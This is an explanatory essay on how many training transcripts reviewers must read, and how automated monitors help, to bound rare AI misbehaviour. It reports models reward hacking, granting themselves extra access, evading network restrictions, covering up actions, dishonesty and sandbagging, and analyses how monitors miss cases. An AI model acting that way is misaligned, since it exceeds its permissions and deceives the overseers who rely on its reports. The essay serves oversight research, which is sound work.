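The total is the number of training steps times the episodes per step, and developers of open models sometimes publish both. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on its model R1 and a forerunner, R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 outputs, and the run lasted 10,400 steps:

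10,400 × 512 = 5,324,800 outputs

DeepSeek's system generated outputs in rounds of 8,192 and split each round into 16 batches. It is easy to mistake a round for a step and calculate a total of 85 million outputs, which is 16 times too many. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in the version published in *Nature*, defines a step as a single update of the model, which is consistent with 512 outputs per step.

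The paper describes the 10,400 steps as 1.6 passes through the training questions, which implies 208,000 questions, but its table of training data lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions. If the 1.6 passes were through those 80,000, the run would have had about two million outputs. The step count is more direct evidence of the number of outputs, which is in the millions either way.

Several runs from 2026 were smaller. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a paper on teaching models to use tools, reports a total of 640,000 episodes, from 500 steps of 1,280 episodes each. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) trained small models on mathematics with 1,024 episodes per step. For one of those models, Qwen3-4B, the researchers used the checkpoint from step 460, after 471,040 episodes.

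Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes much larger steps of 25,088 episodes each, from 16 attempts at each of 1,568 prompts. The report includes a timeline of 30 steps for each of its two models, or 752,640 episodes per model. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trained a robot's planning model on only 2,304 episodes.

Some of these totals include only the episodes that the algorithm learned from. Xiaomi's system discards a group of 16 attempts if they all pass or all fail, because the algorithm can't learn anything from that group. The system in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), which generates training environments automatically, makes 18 attempts at each prompt and keeps 16.

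If a model finds a trick that fools a grader every time, all 16 attempts pass and the system may discard the whole group. A reviewer who samples only the retained episodes could then find few or no cases of the trick. The review's report should therefore state whether its bound covers every episode generated or only those used for training.

Other developers publish too little to calculate a total. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a training phase with about 200,000 prompts and several responses to each, so the phase had at least 400,000 episodes if it used every prompt. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports 4,096 episodes per step but no total. It also reports that a step took about 1,500 seconds and that all the training took two months. At that pace, two months of reinforcement learning alone would have produced about 14 million episodes. The true figure must be lower, since the two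 months also included other training and trial runs.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to publish episode counts for their flagship models. The reward-code error affected 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, but without a total, outsiders can't calculate how many episodes that was.

### From a rate to a number of episodes

Multiplying an upper bound by the number of episodes in the run turns it into a count. After 3,000 clean transcripts, the 95% upper bound is 0.1%, so in a run of five million episodes the behavior could still occur in up to about 5,000.

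A shortcut gives the same answer. Each of the 3,000 transcripts stands for about 1,667 episodes, and the upper bound is three times that.

| Run | Episodes per step | Steps | Episodes | Affected episodes still possible after 3,000 clean transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot planner | 384 | 6 | 2,304 | None (the sample would cover the whole run) |
| Qwen3-4B on mathematics | 1,024 | 460 | 471,040 | About 470 |
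| Tool-use model | 1,280 | 500 | 640,000 | About 640 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 30 steps | 25,088 | 30 | 752,640 | About 750 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 512 | 10,400 | 5,324,800 | About 5,300 |

Xiaomi reports that confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% of episodes throughout training. Each step had 25,088 episodes, so there could still have been up to about 500 confirmed hacked episodes per step, or about 15,000 over the 30 steps.

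### Sampling from a run of limited size

The formula (1 − p)^n treats the run as infinite. An exact calculation is possible for a run of N episodes, D of which show the behavior.

A random sample of n transcripts from a run of N episodes leaves N − n episodes unread, so the first affected episode is unread with probability (N − n)/N. If it is, N − n − 1 of the other N − 1 episodes are unread, so the second affected episode is also unread with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying these fractions for all D affected episodes gives the probability of a clean sample. The number of affected episodes in the sample follows a hypergeometric distribution.

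The D fractions are nearly equal, so we can replace each with a typical one from the middle of the series, 1 − n/(N − (D − 1)/2). Setting the product equal to α and solving for n gives

n ≈ (1 − α^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

*Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* uses the hypergeometric distribution for a shipment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. With a perfect test, the approximation gives 62.5, so an inspector would need to test 63 animals for a 95% chance of finding an infected one. The exact calculation also gives 63. Under the formula for an infinite population, the inspector would need to test 99 of the 100.

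The difference is usually negligible for training runs. This table gives the number of transcripts needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

| Episodes in the run | Affected episodes at 1 in 1,000 | Transcripts to read | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 950 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2,588 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 2,950 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,990 | 0.3% |
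| 5,000,000 | 5,000 | 2,994 | 0.06% |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 2,995 | 0.003% |

From the third row to the last, the run grows 1,000-fold and the reviewer reads only 45 more transcripts. Each random draw has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a case, however many episodes are left unread. *Detecting target species* gives a similar plateau of 2,996 for ecologists sampling to detect a species, at the same rate and error. But the number of affected episodes the review could miss grows in proportion to the run, from 100 to 100,000.

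A fixed percentage is therefore a bad rule for choosing a sample size, because it doesn't depend on the rate that the developer cares about. Reading 1% of the robot planner's run would take 23 transcripts and give an upper bound of about 12%. Reading 1% of R1-Zero's would take about 53,000 and give an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000.

The finite-run formula is worth using when the set of episodes is small. For the robot planner, the endless-run formula gives a sample of 2,995 transcripts for a target of 1 in 1,000, which is more than the run contains. In a run of this size, the rate exceeds the target only if at least three episodes are affected. If three are affected, a sample of 1,455 transcripts has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

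It also helps with short stretches of a large run. Suppose a reviewer wants to check that no more than 1 in 1,000 outputs are affected in one of R1-Zero's rounds of 8,192 outputs, all from the same version of the model. Nine affected outputs would exceed that limit, and the reviewer needs 2,319 transcripts to rule out that many, about 23% fewer than the endless-run formula gives.

### What "none in the whole run" would cost

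To claim that the behavior never occurred in the run, a reviewer has to rule out even a single case. When D is 1, the sample includes the affected episode with probability n/N, so the reviewer has to read 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of including it. The required share is smaller when more episodes are affected.

| Affected episodes in the run | Share to read for a 95% chance of including at least one | Transcripts out of five million |
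|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4,750,000 |
| 2 | 78% | 3,882,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 1,294,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 148,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15,000 |

The shares are almost the same for any run much larger than the number of affected episodes. A developer who read half of a very large run and found nothing still could not rule out four affected episodes, because there is a 1 in 16 chance (just over 6%) that all four were in the unread half.

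For R1-Zero, the first row would mean reading about 5.06 million outputs. A sample of 3,000 from that run has about a 0.06% chance of including a particular output. If exactly one output showed the behavior and 1,775 reviewers each read their own sample of 3,000, on average one of them would find it.

The claim is even harder to support if the reader can miss cases. With a sensitivity of s, the chance of finding a single case is s × n/N. A reader with a sensitivity of 0.9 has only a 90% chance of finding it after reading every transcript in the run, so no sample size is large enough for 95% confidence. To support the claim, s must be at least 0.95, and demonstrating that requires planting 59 cases and having the reader find all of them.

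### How long the reading takes

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English nonfiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most between 175 and 300. At 240 words per minute, a 10,000-word transcript takes about 42 minutes to read. Reading 2,995 of them, the number needed for a target of 1 in 1,000, takes about 2,080 hours, or roughly one working year. The total is about 2,850 hours at 175 words per minute and 1,660 at 300.

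The length of the transcripts makes a much bigger difference. The five minutes per transcript assumed earlier is enough to read about 1,200 words, which is a realistic length for a short mathematics problem but not for an agent working on software. Developers usually report length in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The next table uses the rough rule that a token is three-quarters of a word in English prose.

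| Average transcript | Time for one | Hours for a target of 1 in 100 (299 transcripts) | Hours for a target of 1 in 1,000 (2,995 transcripts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 521 tokens | 1.6 minutes | 8 | 80 |
| 3,917 tokens | 12 minutes | 61 | 610 |
| 10,000 words | 42 minutes | 208 | 2,080 |
| 110,000 tokens | 5.7 hours | 1,700 | 17,200 |
| 150,000 tokens | 7.8 hours | 2,300 | 23,400 |

The first two lengths come from a single run in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, where the median output of Qwen3-4B grew from 521 tokens at the start of training to 3,917. A transcript from the end of such a run may take a reviewer more than seven times as long to read as one from the beginning.

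The last two rows come from Xiaomi's report, which gives 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per episode, about the length of a novel. At that length, one person would need about nine to twelve years to check for a behavior that occurs in 1 in 1,000 episodes.

The median length is also a poor basis for budgeting reading time, because a few very long transcripts can take up much of it. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, the median episode has 31 model turns, but the mean is 59.7 and one episode in twenty has 211 or more. If reading time is proportional to the number of turns, a reviewer who budgets for the median will need almost twice the time planned. The longest 5% account for more than a sixth of the reading, and the reviewer can't leave them out without changing which episodes the bound covers.

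All these figures assume that people read transcripts as fast as ordinary prose. Proofs and code take longer to check, but readers can skim repeated test output. A developer can get a better estimate by timing a few readers on a random batch.

Skimming saves less time than it seems to, because it lowers the sensitivity s, which raises the number of transcripts needed. Suppose s is 0.9 for careful reading and 0.6 for skimming at twice the speed. The reviewer then needs 1.5 times as many transcripts at half the time each, which saves 25% overall. If skimming at three times the speed lowers s to 0.2, the review takes 50% longer than careful reading. Reading twice as fast saves time only if s stays above half its original value.

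At any plausible reading speed, one person would take far too long to support a claim of "none in the whole run." One person would need about 1,650 years to read 95% of five million episodes with transcripts of 10,000 words each. The 30 steps in Xiaomi's timeline contain far fewer episodes, but the transcripts are so long that reading 95% of them would take more than 2,000 years.

### When a small sample is enough

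A small sample works well if the developer is worried about common faults. If a reviewer reads 299 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no cases of a behavior, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 1 of every 100 episodes, whether the run has half a million episodes or a hundred million. At 10,000 words per transcript, one person could read the sample in about five weeks. If 2% of episodes contained reward hacking, which is the upper limit given in Xiaomi's report, a random sample of 149 would have a 95% chance of including a case.

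Common faults are also the most likely to shape the model. Once training has made a rewarded trick common, a modest sample of transcripts from the last stage will probably include an example.

But a rare behavior can influence training more than its rate suggests. DeepSeek's algorithm weights each attempt by taking its score, subtracting the group's average, and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. In a group of 16 attempts, each passing attempt gets a weight of 1 if eight pass, but almost 4 if it is the only one. A hack that provides the only passing attempt at a hard task is therefore reinforced unusually strongly, and a sample drawn before the hack becomes common will probably miss it.

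Whether the rate or the count matters more depends on how the behavior does harm. The rate is a reasonable guide for a bad habit that the model learns in training, but the developer needs the count for an action that does damage the moment it happens.

Some of the hacks in Xiaomi's report used the internet. When asked to fix a bug in an old version of the testing tool pytest, the model installed a newer version and looked for the fix in its source code. That did little harm outside the task, but an agent with the same access might upload private files. If uploads like that happened in 20 of five million episodes, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 1.2% chance of including any of them. A 95% chance would require a sample of about 696,000 transcripts, which would take some 240 years to read at 10,000 words each.

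A clean sample is almost no evidence against behavior this rare, so the developer has to prevent it or detect it another way. Xiaomi restricted network access for its agents' isolated containers. This safeguard applies to every episode, whether or not anyone reads the transcript.

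## Checking the arithmetic against published training reviews

Most of the failure rates so far were hypothetical. Anthropic has published some real ones, for errors in its training setup and for its models' behavior, so we can calculate how large a sample a reviewer would have needed to find each kind of failure.

### Two errors that exposed a model's reasoning

Anthropic tries to hide a model's reasoning from the code that calculates its rewards, but two technical errors exposed it.

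The larger error affected about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. Anthropic found it in office tasks, tasks that involve operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The same error affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gives no percentage for those.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes the smaller error, which affected less than 0.01% of training episodes, disproportionately late ones. In every affected episode, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

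*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, claims that an audit of 100 random samples would likely have caught the 8% error. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for the reasoning text.) The claim appears in an appendix that the post's author describes as wild speculation about events inside Anthropic.

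The arithmetic supports this claim. At a rate of 8%, the chance that the audit's 100 samples include no cases is 0.92^100, or 0.02%. Even 36 samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one. At five minutes each, those would take three hours to check, which fits Redwood's estimate that noticing the problem in the earlier models should have taken a few person-hours. The error may have been less common in those models, but 100 samples have at least a 95% chance of including any error that affects 3% of episodes or more.

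### What the 100 samples depend on

Redwood's samples are records of exactly what the reward code received. An ordinary transcript shows what the model wrote but not which parts of it reached the grader, so reading only transcripts has zero sensitivity to this error. A random sample of 200,000 transcripts from the Mythos Preview run would include about 16,000 affected episodes, and all of them could look normal.

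Redwood's most important condition is that the person checking the samples knows that the reward code should not receive the reasoning. Someone checking only that the grader awards the right scores might see the reasoning in its input and not recognize it as an error. Redwood suspects that this kind of miscommunication was a continuing problem. Anthropic also exposed the reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, which Redwood attributes to unclear priorities about whether to avoid doing so.

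The formula for imperfect readers overestimates the chance of detection here. With a sensitivity of 0.1, it gives a 55% chance that 100 samples reveal the 8% error. That figure is right only if the reader has an independent 10% chance of recognizing the error in each of the roughly eight affected samples. But a reader who doesn't know the rule will miss the error in all of them. If there is a 10% chance that someone explained the rule to the reader, the chance of catching the error is about 10%, and more samples will not raise it.

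The sample also has to represent the whole run. A hundred samples of ordinary programming tasks would contain no cases of the error, because it was in other parts of the mix. Redwood acknowledges that a developer may not have a representative sample until it has trained its first production model with a new set of environments, but the developer could still catch the error before training the next one.

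Redwood describes the error as affecting 8% of environments, while Anthropic's figure is 8% of episodes. The difference matters to an auditor who checks one episode from each of 100 randomly chosen environments. If the affected episodes all came from 2% of the environments, this auditor would catch the error about 87% of the time. An auditor who drew 100 episodes at random from the whole run would catch it 99.98% of the time, however the error was distributed.

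### Catching the smaller error

A sample of 100 episodes has less than a 1% chance of including the Opus 4.6 error that affected under 0.01% of episodes. A 95% chance would require checking at least 29,956 episodes, which would take about 2,500 hours at five minutes each. Redwood agrees that this error would have been harder to spot, but says it could still have influenced the model because the affected episodes were concentrated near the end of training. It suggests aiming some audits at the most influential parts of a run.

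Auditing only the end of the run would have helped, but perhaps not enough. If every affected episode had been in the last tenth of training, the rate there would have been at most 0.1%, and a 95% chance of finding at least one would have required at least 2,995 samples from that tenth.

Sampling each type of task separately could work better, because the error affected only one type. Suppose a run has 200 types of task and an auditor checks 29 episodes of each, or 5,800 in total. The auditor has a 95% chance of catching any error that affects at least 10% of the episodes of one type, even if that type is a tiny part of the run. This plan would have been effective against the Opus 4.6 error only if the error affected a large share of the report-writing tasks, and the system card does not give that share.

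Redwood also proposes an automated test, which would not depend on human readers remembering the rule. A program picks random episodes, changes only the reasoning, and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the reward code can probably see the reasoning. A developer could run this test on 30,000 episodes. Its sensitivity is below 1 because it would miss an exposed episode if the new reasoning happened to earn the same reward.

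### The review of Mythos Preview's training

The most detailed figures on a model's own behavior come from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the training process. Claude Opus 4.6 summarized them in stages and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

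The review's summarizing tool flagged the model for giving itself more access to its computing environment than the task allowed in about 0.2% of episodes. The model tried to get around restrictions on its network access in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the network access only to complete its task.

This table shows what a smaller review by human readers would have found at those rates if they had recognized every case and each transcript had contained 10,000 words.

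| Behavior | Reported rate | Chance that 1,000 random transcripts contain none | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of at least one | Reading time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining extra access | 0.2% | 14% | 1,497 | Half a working year |
| Trying to get around network restrictions | 0.05% | 61% | 5,990 | Two working years |
| Succeeding | 0.01% | 90% | 29,956 | Ten working years |

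A team that read 1,000 transcripts would probably have found the first behavior and missed the other two. Its 95% upper bound for each behavior it missed would have been 0.3%. That bound is correct, but it is 30 times the reported rate of successful attempts.

Looking for attempts requires about a fifth as much reading as looking for successes, because only about one attempt in five succeeded. A sample of 5,990 transcripts has a 95% chance of including an attempt but only a 45% chance of including a success. If a failed attempt is nearly as worrying as a successful one, the reviewer should count both.

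A reviewer can save more time by sampling only episodes in which the behavior was possible. The 0.05% is a share of all training episodes, and in many of those the model may have had no use for network access. Anthropic says attempts were rare even where they could have been useful, but does not publish a separate rate for those episodes. If those episodes made up 10% of the run and contained all the attempts, the rate among them would be 0.5%, and 598 transcripts from that group would be enough.

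### How accurate the reported rates are

Random variation is a minor concern in a review this large. In a sample of 300,000 transcripts, a rate of 0.01% is 30 cases. The exact two-sided 95% interval for the rate is 0.007% to 0.014%, so chance alone is unlikely to have doubled or halved it.

The accuracy of the summarizing tool matters more. If the tool wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless transcripts as involving extra access, those false alarms account for half of the reported 0.2%. If it misses half of the real cases and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.4%. The detection rate of about 90% in Anthropic's test of known reward hacks is not enough to determine the true rate, because it is a share of hacks rather than of transcripts.

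Cases can also disappear between the transcript and the researcher. The summary has to mention the behavior, the rating has to be high enough to attract attention, and the researcher has to recognize the problem. If these steps work 80%, 90% and 90% of the time, the review has a sensitivity of about 0.65.

These losses matter most for behaviors the review did not find. Anthropic saw no sign of unexpected coherent goals, and no clear case of deceptive or highly surprising action that was not at least roughly aimed at solving the task. The card gives no upper bound on the rate of either. The next table gives one, assuming Anthropic drew exactly 200,000 transcripts at random from the whole run.

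| Sensitivity of the whole review | 95% upper bound on the rate | Affected episodes still possible in a run of five million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015% | About 75 |
| 0.5 | 0.003% | About 150 |
| 0.1 | 0.015% | About 750 |
| 0 | None | Any number |

Even at a sensitivity of 0.1, the bound is one-twentieth of what a perfect reader could get from 1,000 transcripts. Summarizing a very large sample therefore works well for detecting behavior that shows up in summaries. But sensitivity could be close to zero for a hidden goal, because a model that pursued one competently would produce transcripts that look like ordinary work.

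### Why a 24-hour test missed the worst behavior

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely. A team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, including one that replayed a week of real prompts from Anthropic's internal coding tools. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic saw the model's most concerning behavior only later, during monitored use by staff.

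Anthropic explains this partly by saying that "many of the worst behaviors are rare", so finding them takes a large number of transcripts. In internal use, clearly dishonest behavior by early versions of the model appeared in less than 0.0002% of monitored completions (a completion is a single response from the model). At that rate, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case would take at least 1.5 million completions. If the replayed prompts had produced 100,000 completions, the chance that they included a case would have been at most 18%.

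Clear cases of an early version covering up something it had done were rarer still, appearing in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A reviewer would need to read about three million transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

Rarity was only part of the problem. Anthropic also concluded that the test had not put enough pressure on the model in long working sessions, that its automated tester was poor at imitating very long transcripts, and that the deadline led people to focus on blatant failures. If a behavior appears only after hours of work on a real network, its rate in short simulated sessions is zero, so even a million of them without a failure would not measure its rate in real use.

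Anthropic had already acknowledged a similar limit in its February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, where it wrote that the around 100,000 queries in the model's automated behavioral audit were "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures". The queries came from about 750 scenario descriptions, so they were far from independent. If a failure depends entirely on the scenario, the sample size is 750, and the 95% upper bound after a clean result is 0.4% instead of 0.003%. That bound would apply only to scenarios like those the researchers wrote, because the scenarios were not drawn at random from real use.

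### What other reviews have published

Anthropic's reviews of training transcripts have become easier to check over time. In the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic described the review that found the false theorem, but said only that it had reviewed "a sample" and gave no size or rates. One case in a sample of 100 gives an upper bound of about 4.7%, while one in 100,000 gives about 0.0047%. Without the sample size, readers can tell that the problem existed but not whether it was common.

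| Model | Card published | Transcripts in the training review | Rates in the training review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | "A sample" | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Several hundred thousand | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Several hundred thousand | About 0.2%, 0.05% and 0.01% for three behaviors |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Several hundred thousand | About 0.1% for one behavior |

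The 0.1% in the last row is the rate of episodes in which Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the stated purpose of the task. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would contain no such episodes 37% of the time. Anthropic calls this an increase over what it had "anecdotally" found in earlier models, so there is no earlier rate to compare with the 0.1%. In two random samples of 300,000 transcripts, a rise from 0.05% to 0.1%, for example, would increase the number of cases from about 150 to about 300, far too large a difference to be chance. Publishing the same rate for each new model would let readers check such trends.

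A rate for a whole run can also hide large differences within the run. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that awareness of graders differed between groups of coding environments and increased during training.

### A published clean result that gives a bound

One of Anthropic's published checks comes close to a complete review with no failures, although it covered tests of dangerous capabilities rather than training. A model graded a random sample of 1,000 Opus 4.6 transcripts for signs of sandbagging. A researcher then reviewed the grader's responses for every transcript that scored above zero for sandbagging or at least 3 out of 10 for other concerning behavior. Anthropic reports finding no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6.

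Assuming the grader catches every case, the exact 95% upper bound is 0.30% of those evaluation transcripts. If it caught only 78% of cases, as METR's best monitors did with prompted examples of sandbagging, the bound would be 0.38%.

That bound applies to a mixture of models. The transcripts came from two partly trained versions of Opus 4.6, the final version, and a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. If the final version produced a quarter of the sample, the bound for that version alone would be about 1.2%. The claim also covers only explicit sandbagging. Anthropic says a check like this one could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never puts into words.

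### What a review needs to publish

The Mythos Preview card gives more figures than the earlier ones, but still too few for an outsider to calculate a reliable bound.

| What the calculation needs | What the Mythos Preview card says |
|---|---|
| The exact number of transcripts | "Several hundred thousand" |
| The set of episodes they came from | "Much of the training process" |
| How the reviewers chose them | That they were a sample, but not whether it was random |
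| A definition of each behavior, fixed in advance | General descriptions of what the review found |
| The number of cases of each behavior, including zeros | Three approximate rates, and a list of other behaviors seen at least a few times |
| The chance of recognizing a case in one transcript | No figure |
| The number of selected transcripts that were missing or unreadable | No figure |

Fixing the first row is easy and makes a real difference. "Several hundred thousand" could mean 200,000 or 900,000, and the upper bound after a clean result is 4.5 times as high for 200,000 as for 900,000. The card also reports that people inspected "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts, chosen in various ways, in the alignment assessment as a whole. If those had been a random sample with no failures, the bound would be 1% for 300 transcripts and 0.1% for 3,000.

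Exact counts would also make the longer list of behaviors more useful. Mythos Preview once began a task involving harmful content, recognized the problem partway through and undid its work. If that was the only case in a random sample of 300,000, and the review would have detected any others, the upper bound on the behavior's rate is 4.7/300,000, or about 1 in 63,000.

The chance of recognizing a case, or sensitivity, is the hardest figure to supply, because measuring it means planting known cases of each behavior and putting them through the whole process, from the summary to the researcher's decision. A developer that has not done this can still publish a bound using an assumed sensitivity, as long as it states the assumption.

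A developer can publish a bound on the rate without revealing how many episodes its training run contained, because the size of a large run hardly affects the bound. It does need to say what share of the episodes left a readable transcript.

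## Combining automated screening with human reading

In Anthropic's largest reviews, a model read several hundred thousand transcripts and people followed up on a small fraction of them. A two-stage review is a sampling plan that divides the work the same way. First, an automated monitor reads every transcript, or a very large random sample, and flags those that look concerning. Then people read some of the flagged transcripts to find cases, and some of the unflagged ones to find what the monitor missed.

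### How much reading a monitor saves

Suppose a behavior occurs in 1 of every 10,000 episodes in a run of five million. The monitor flags 1% of all transcripts and catches 90% of the real cases.

| | Transcripts | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50,000 | 450 | 0.9% |
| Not flagged | 4,950,000 | 50 | About 1 in 99,000 |
| Whole run | 5,000,000 | 500 | 1 in 10,000 |

A reviewer who reads 332 randomly chosen flagged transcripts has a 95% chance of including at least one case. Without the monitor, the reviewer would have to read 29,956 transcripts for the same chance. At five minutes per transcript, the reading takes 28 hours with the monitor and about 2,500 hours without it.

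Screening reduces the number of transcripts to read by a factor equal to the monitor's sensitivity divided by the share of transcripts it flags, here 0.9/0.01, or 90. A stricter monitor can reduce the reading further even if it misses more cases. One that flags 0.1% of transcripts and catches half the cases reduces the number to 59, but it leaves 250 cases among the unflagged transcripts, which nobody is likely to read.

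### What the saving assumes

If all 332 flagged transcripts are clean, the upper bound for the whole run depends on the monitor's sensitivity. The 95% bound is about 3f/(s × m), where f is the share of transcripts flagged, s is the sensitivity and m is the number of flagged transcripts read.

| Monitor's sensitivity | 95% upper bound after 332 clean flagged transcripts |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01% |
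| 0.5 | 0.018% |
| 0.1 | 0.09% |
| 0.01 | 0.90% |
| Unknown | No useful bound |

A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.01 does no better than flagging 1% of transcripts at random, so it gives the same bound as reading 332 random transcripts.

A developer can estimate s with planted cases, but those cover only the forms of the behavior that someone thought to plant. Reading unflagged transcripts avoids that problem but takes far longer. If the monitor catches 90% of cases, the rate among unflagged transcripts is about 1 in 99,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, a reviewer would have to read about 297,000 unflagged transcripts and find no cases. That is ten times as many transcripts as the review would have needed without a monitor. A monitor that performs exactly as claimed would still fail this check 95% of the time, because a sample that large would usually contain at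 least one of the 50 missed cases.

A smaller check supports a much weaker claim. Suppose people read all the flagged transcripts, find the 450 cases, and then read 3,000 unflagged transcripts without finding any. The unflagged transcripts could still contain about 4,940 cases, so the monitor's sensitivity could be as low as 8%.

Adding more monitors does not remove the need for this check. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, study AI agents that pass selected items to a human assessor. They prove that agreement among the agents cannot show that they are right, and that the assessor's verdicts on the selected items cannot show how many relevant items the agents missed. Without assumptions about the agents, estimating that number requires a random sample of the items they did not pass to the assessor.

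The overlap between two monitors can, however, reveal that they miss many cases. If people check every flag, they can multiply the number of cases that only the first monitor found by the number that only the second found, then divide by the number that both found. If the counts are 30, 30 and 6, the monitors together missed at least 150 cases, assuming that a case found by one monitor is no less likely than other cases to be found by the other. A low result doesn't show that the monitors miss few cases, because cases that neither can detect don't affect any of the counts.

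### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have been checking unflagged documents for years. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails for those it must hand over, using search terms or a classifier to decide which ones people should read. Lawyers call the documents left out the null set. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. An elusion test estimates this share from a random sample of the null set. In the strictest version, "accept on zero", the search passes only if the sample contains no relevant documents.

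One such test took place in a US patent case about cooling fans worn around the neck. According to the law firm Sidley, the two sides disputed whether one of them had handed over all its relevant emails. The null set, which here also included documents that people had read and judged irrelevant, contained 590,706 documents, according to the decision on FindLaw. A sample of 2,397 contained two that should have been handed over. This suggests that about 490 documents were missed in the full set, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 1,550.

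*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in legal review on a similar sample size, 2,399 documents, because it estimates elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin is useless when relevant documents are much rarer than 2%. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) discusses a collection in which only about 0.13% of documents were relevant. If 2,399 documents from its null set were all irrelevant, the upper bound on elusion would be 0.125%, but even a search that found almost nothing could have an elusion rate that low.

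For the same reason, the elusion rate for a rare behavior always looks good. In the training run above, a monitor that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of 1 in 10,000.

Accurate flags can be equally misleading. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) recounts a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but on average they had found 20%. The search may have looked better than it was because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant.

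Elusion tests are also easy to misuse by repeating them. After a failed test, lawyers often retrain the classifier on the sample, review more documents and test again until a sample passes. Lewis and colleagues point out that this makes the review more likely to end because of a lucky sample. A developer who keeps adjusting a monitor until a sample of 3,000 unflagged transcripts contains no failures has the same problem. As with repeated repairs to a model, the developer should report the number of attempts.

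### A bound for the whole run

Suppose people read every flagged transcript and find x cases, then read n random unflagged transcripts and find none. For a run of N episodes, the upper bound on the behavior's rate is

p = x/N + (1 − f) × (1 − α^(1/n)), or about x/N + (1 − f) × 3/n at 95% confidence

The bound assumes that people recognize every case they read, but it assumes nothing about the monitor. If the monitor flags 1% of transcripts, and people find no cases in the 50,000 flagged transcripts or in 3,000 unflagged ones, the bound is 0.099%. Reading 3,000 random transcripts without a monitor gives a bound of 0.1%, so reading the 50,000 flagged transcripts lowers the bound by a hundredth of its value. By the rule for unevenly sampled strata, reading 31 of the flagged transcripts would have given the same bound.

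The flagged transcripts are worth reading to find cases. In the example, they contain 450 cases, while a random sample of 3,000 transcripts contains 0.3 on average. The upper bound for the whole run, including those 450 cases, is 0.108%.

If the monitor has an independent 90% chance of catching each case, it would miss both of two cases only 1% of the time. A reviewer who trusts that figure, reads all the flagged transcripts and finds nothing could therefore be 95% confident that the whole run contains at most one case. A reviewer who doesn't rely on the figure, but also reads 3,000 unflagged transcripts and finds nothing, could be 95% confident only that the run contains at most about 4,940 cases.

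Independence is the weakest part of the assumption. A monitor that doesn't recognize a trick may miss every episode that uses it.

### How monitors performed in one two-stage review

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used this design on tests of AI agents. They used monitors to look for four kinds of flaw, including broken tools and tasks that a model could pass by guessing. For each benchmark, they aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts, and they weighted each transcript by the number it represented. If a benchmark had 500 unflagged transcripts and people read 25, each missed case would count as 20.

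The monitors' sensitivity varied widely. The best combination, GPT-5.4 screening for guessable tasks, caught 93% of cases (95% interval 80% to 100%). The worst, Claude Sonnet 4.6 screening for broken tools, caught 17% (95% interval 0% to 46%). The intervals are wide because the researchers struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed cases, even though they deliberately read a larger share of the flagged transcripts.

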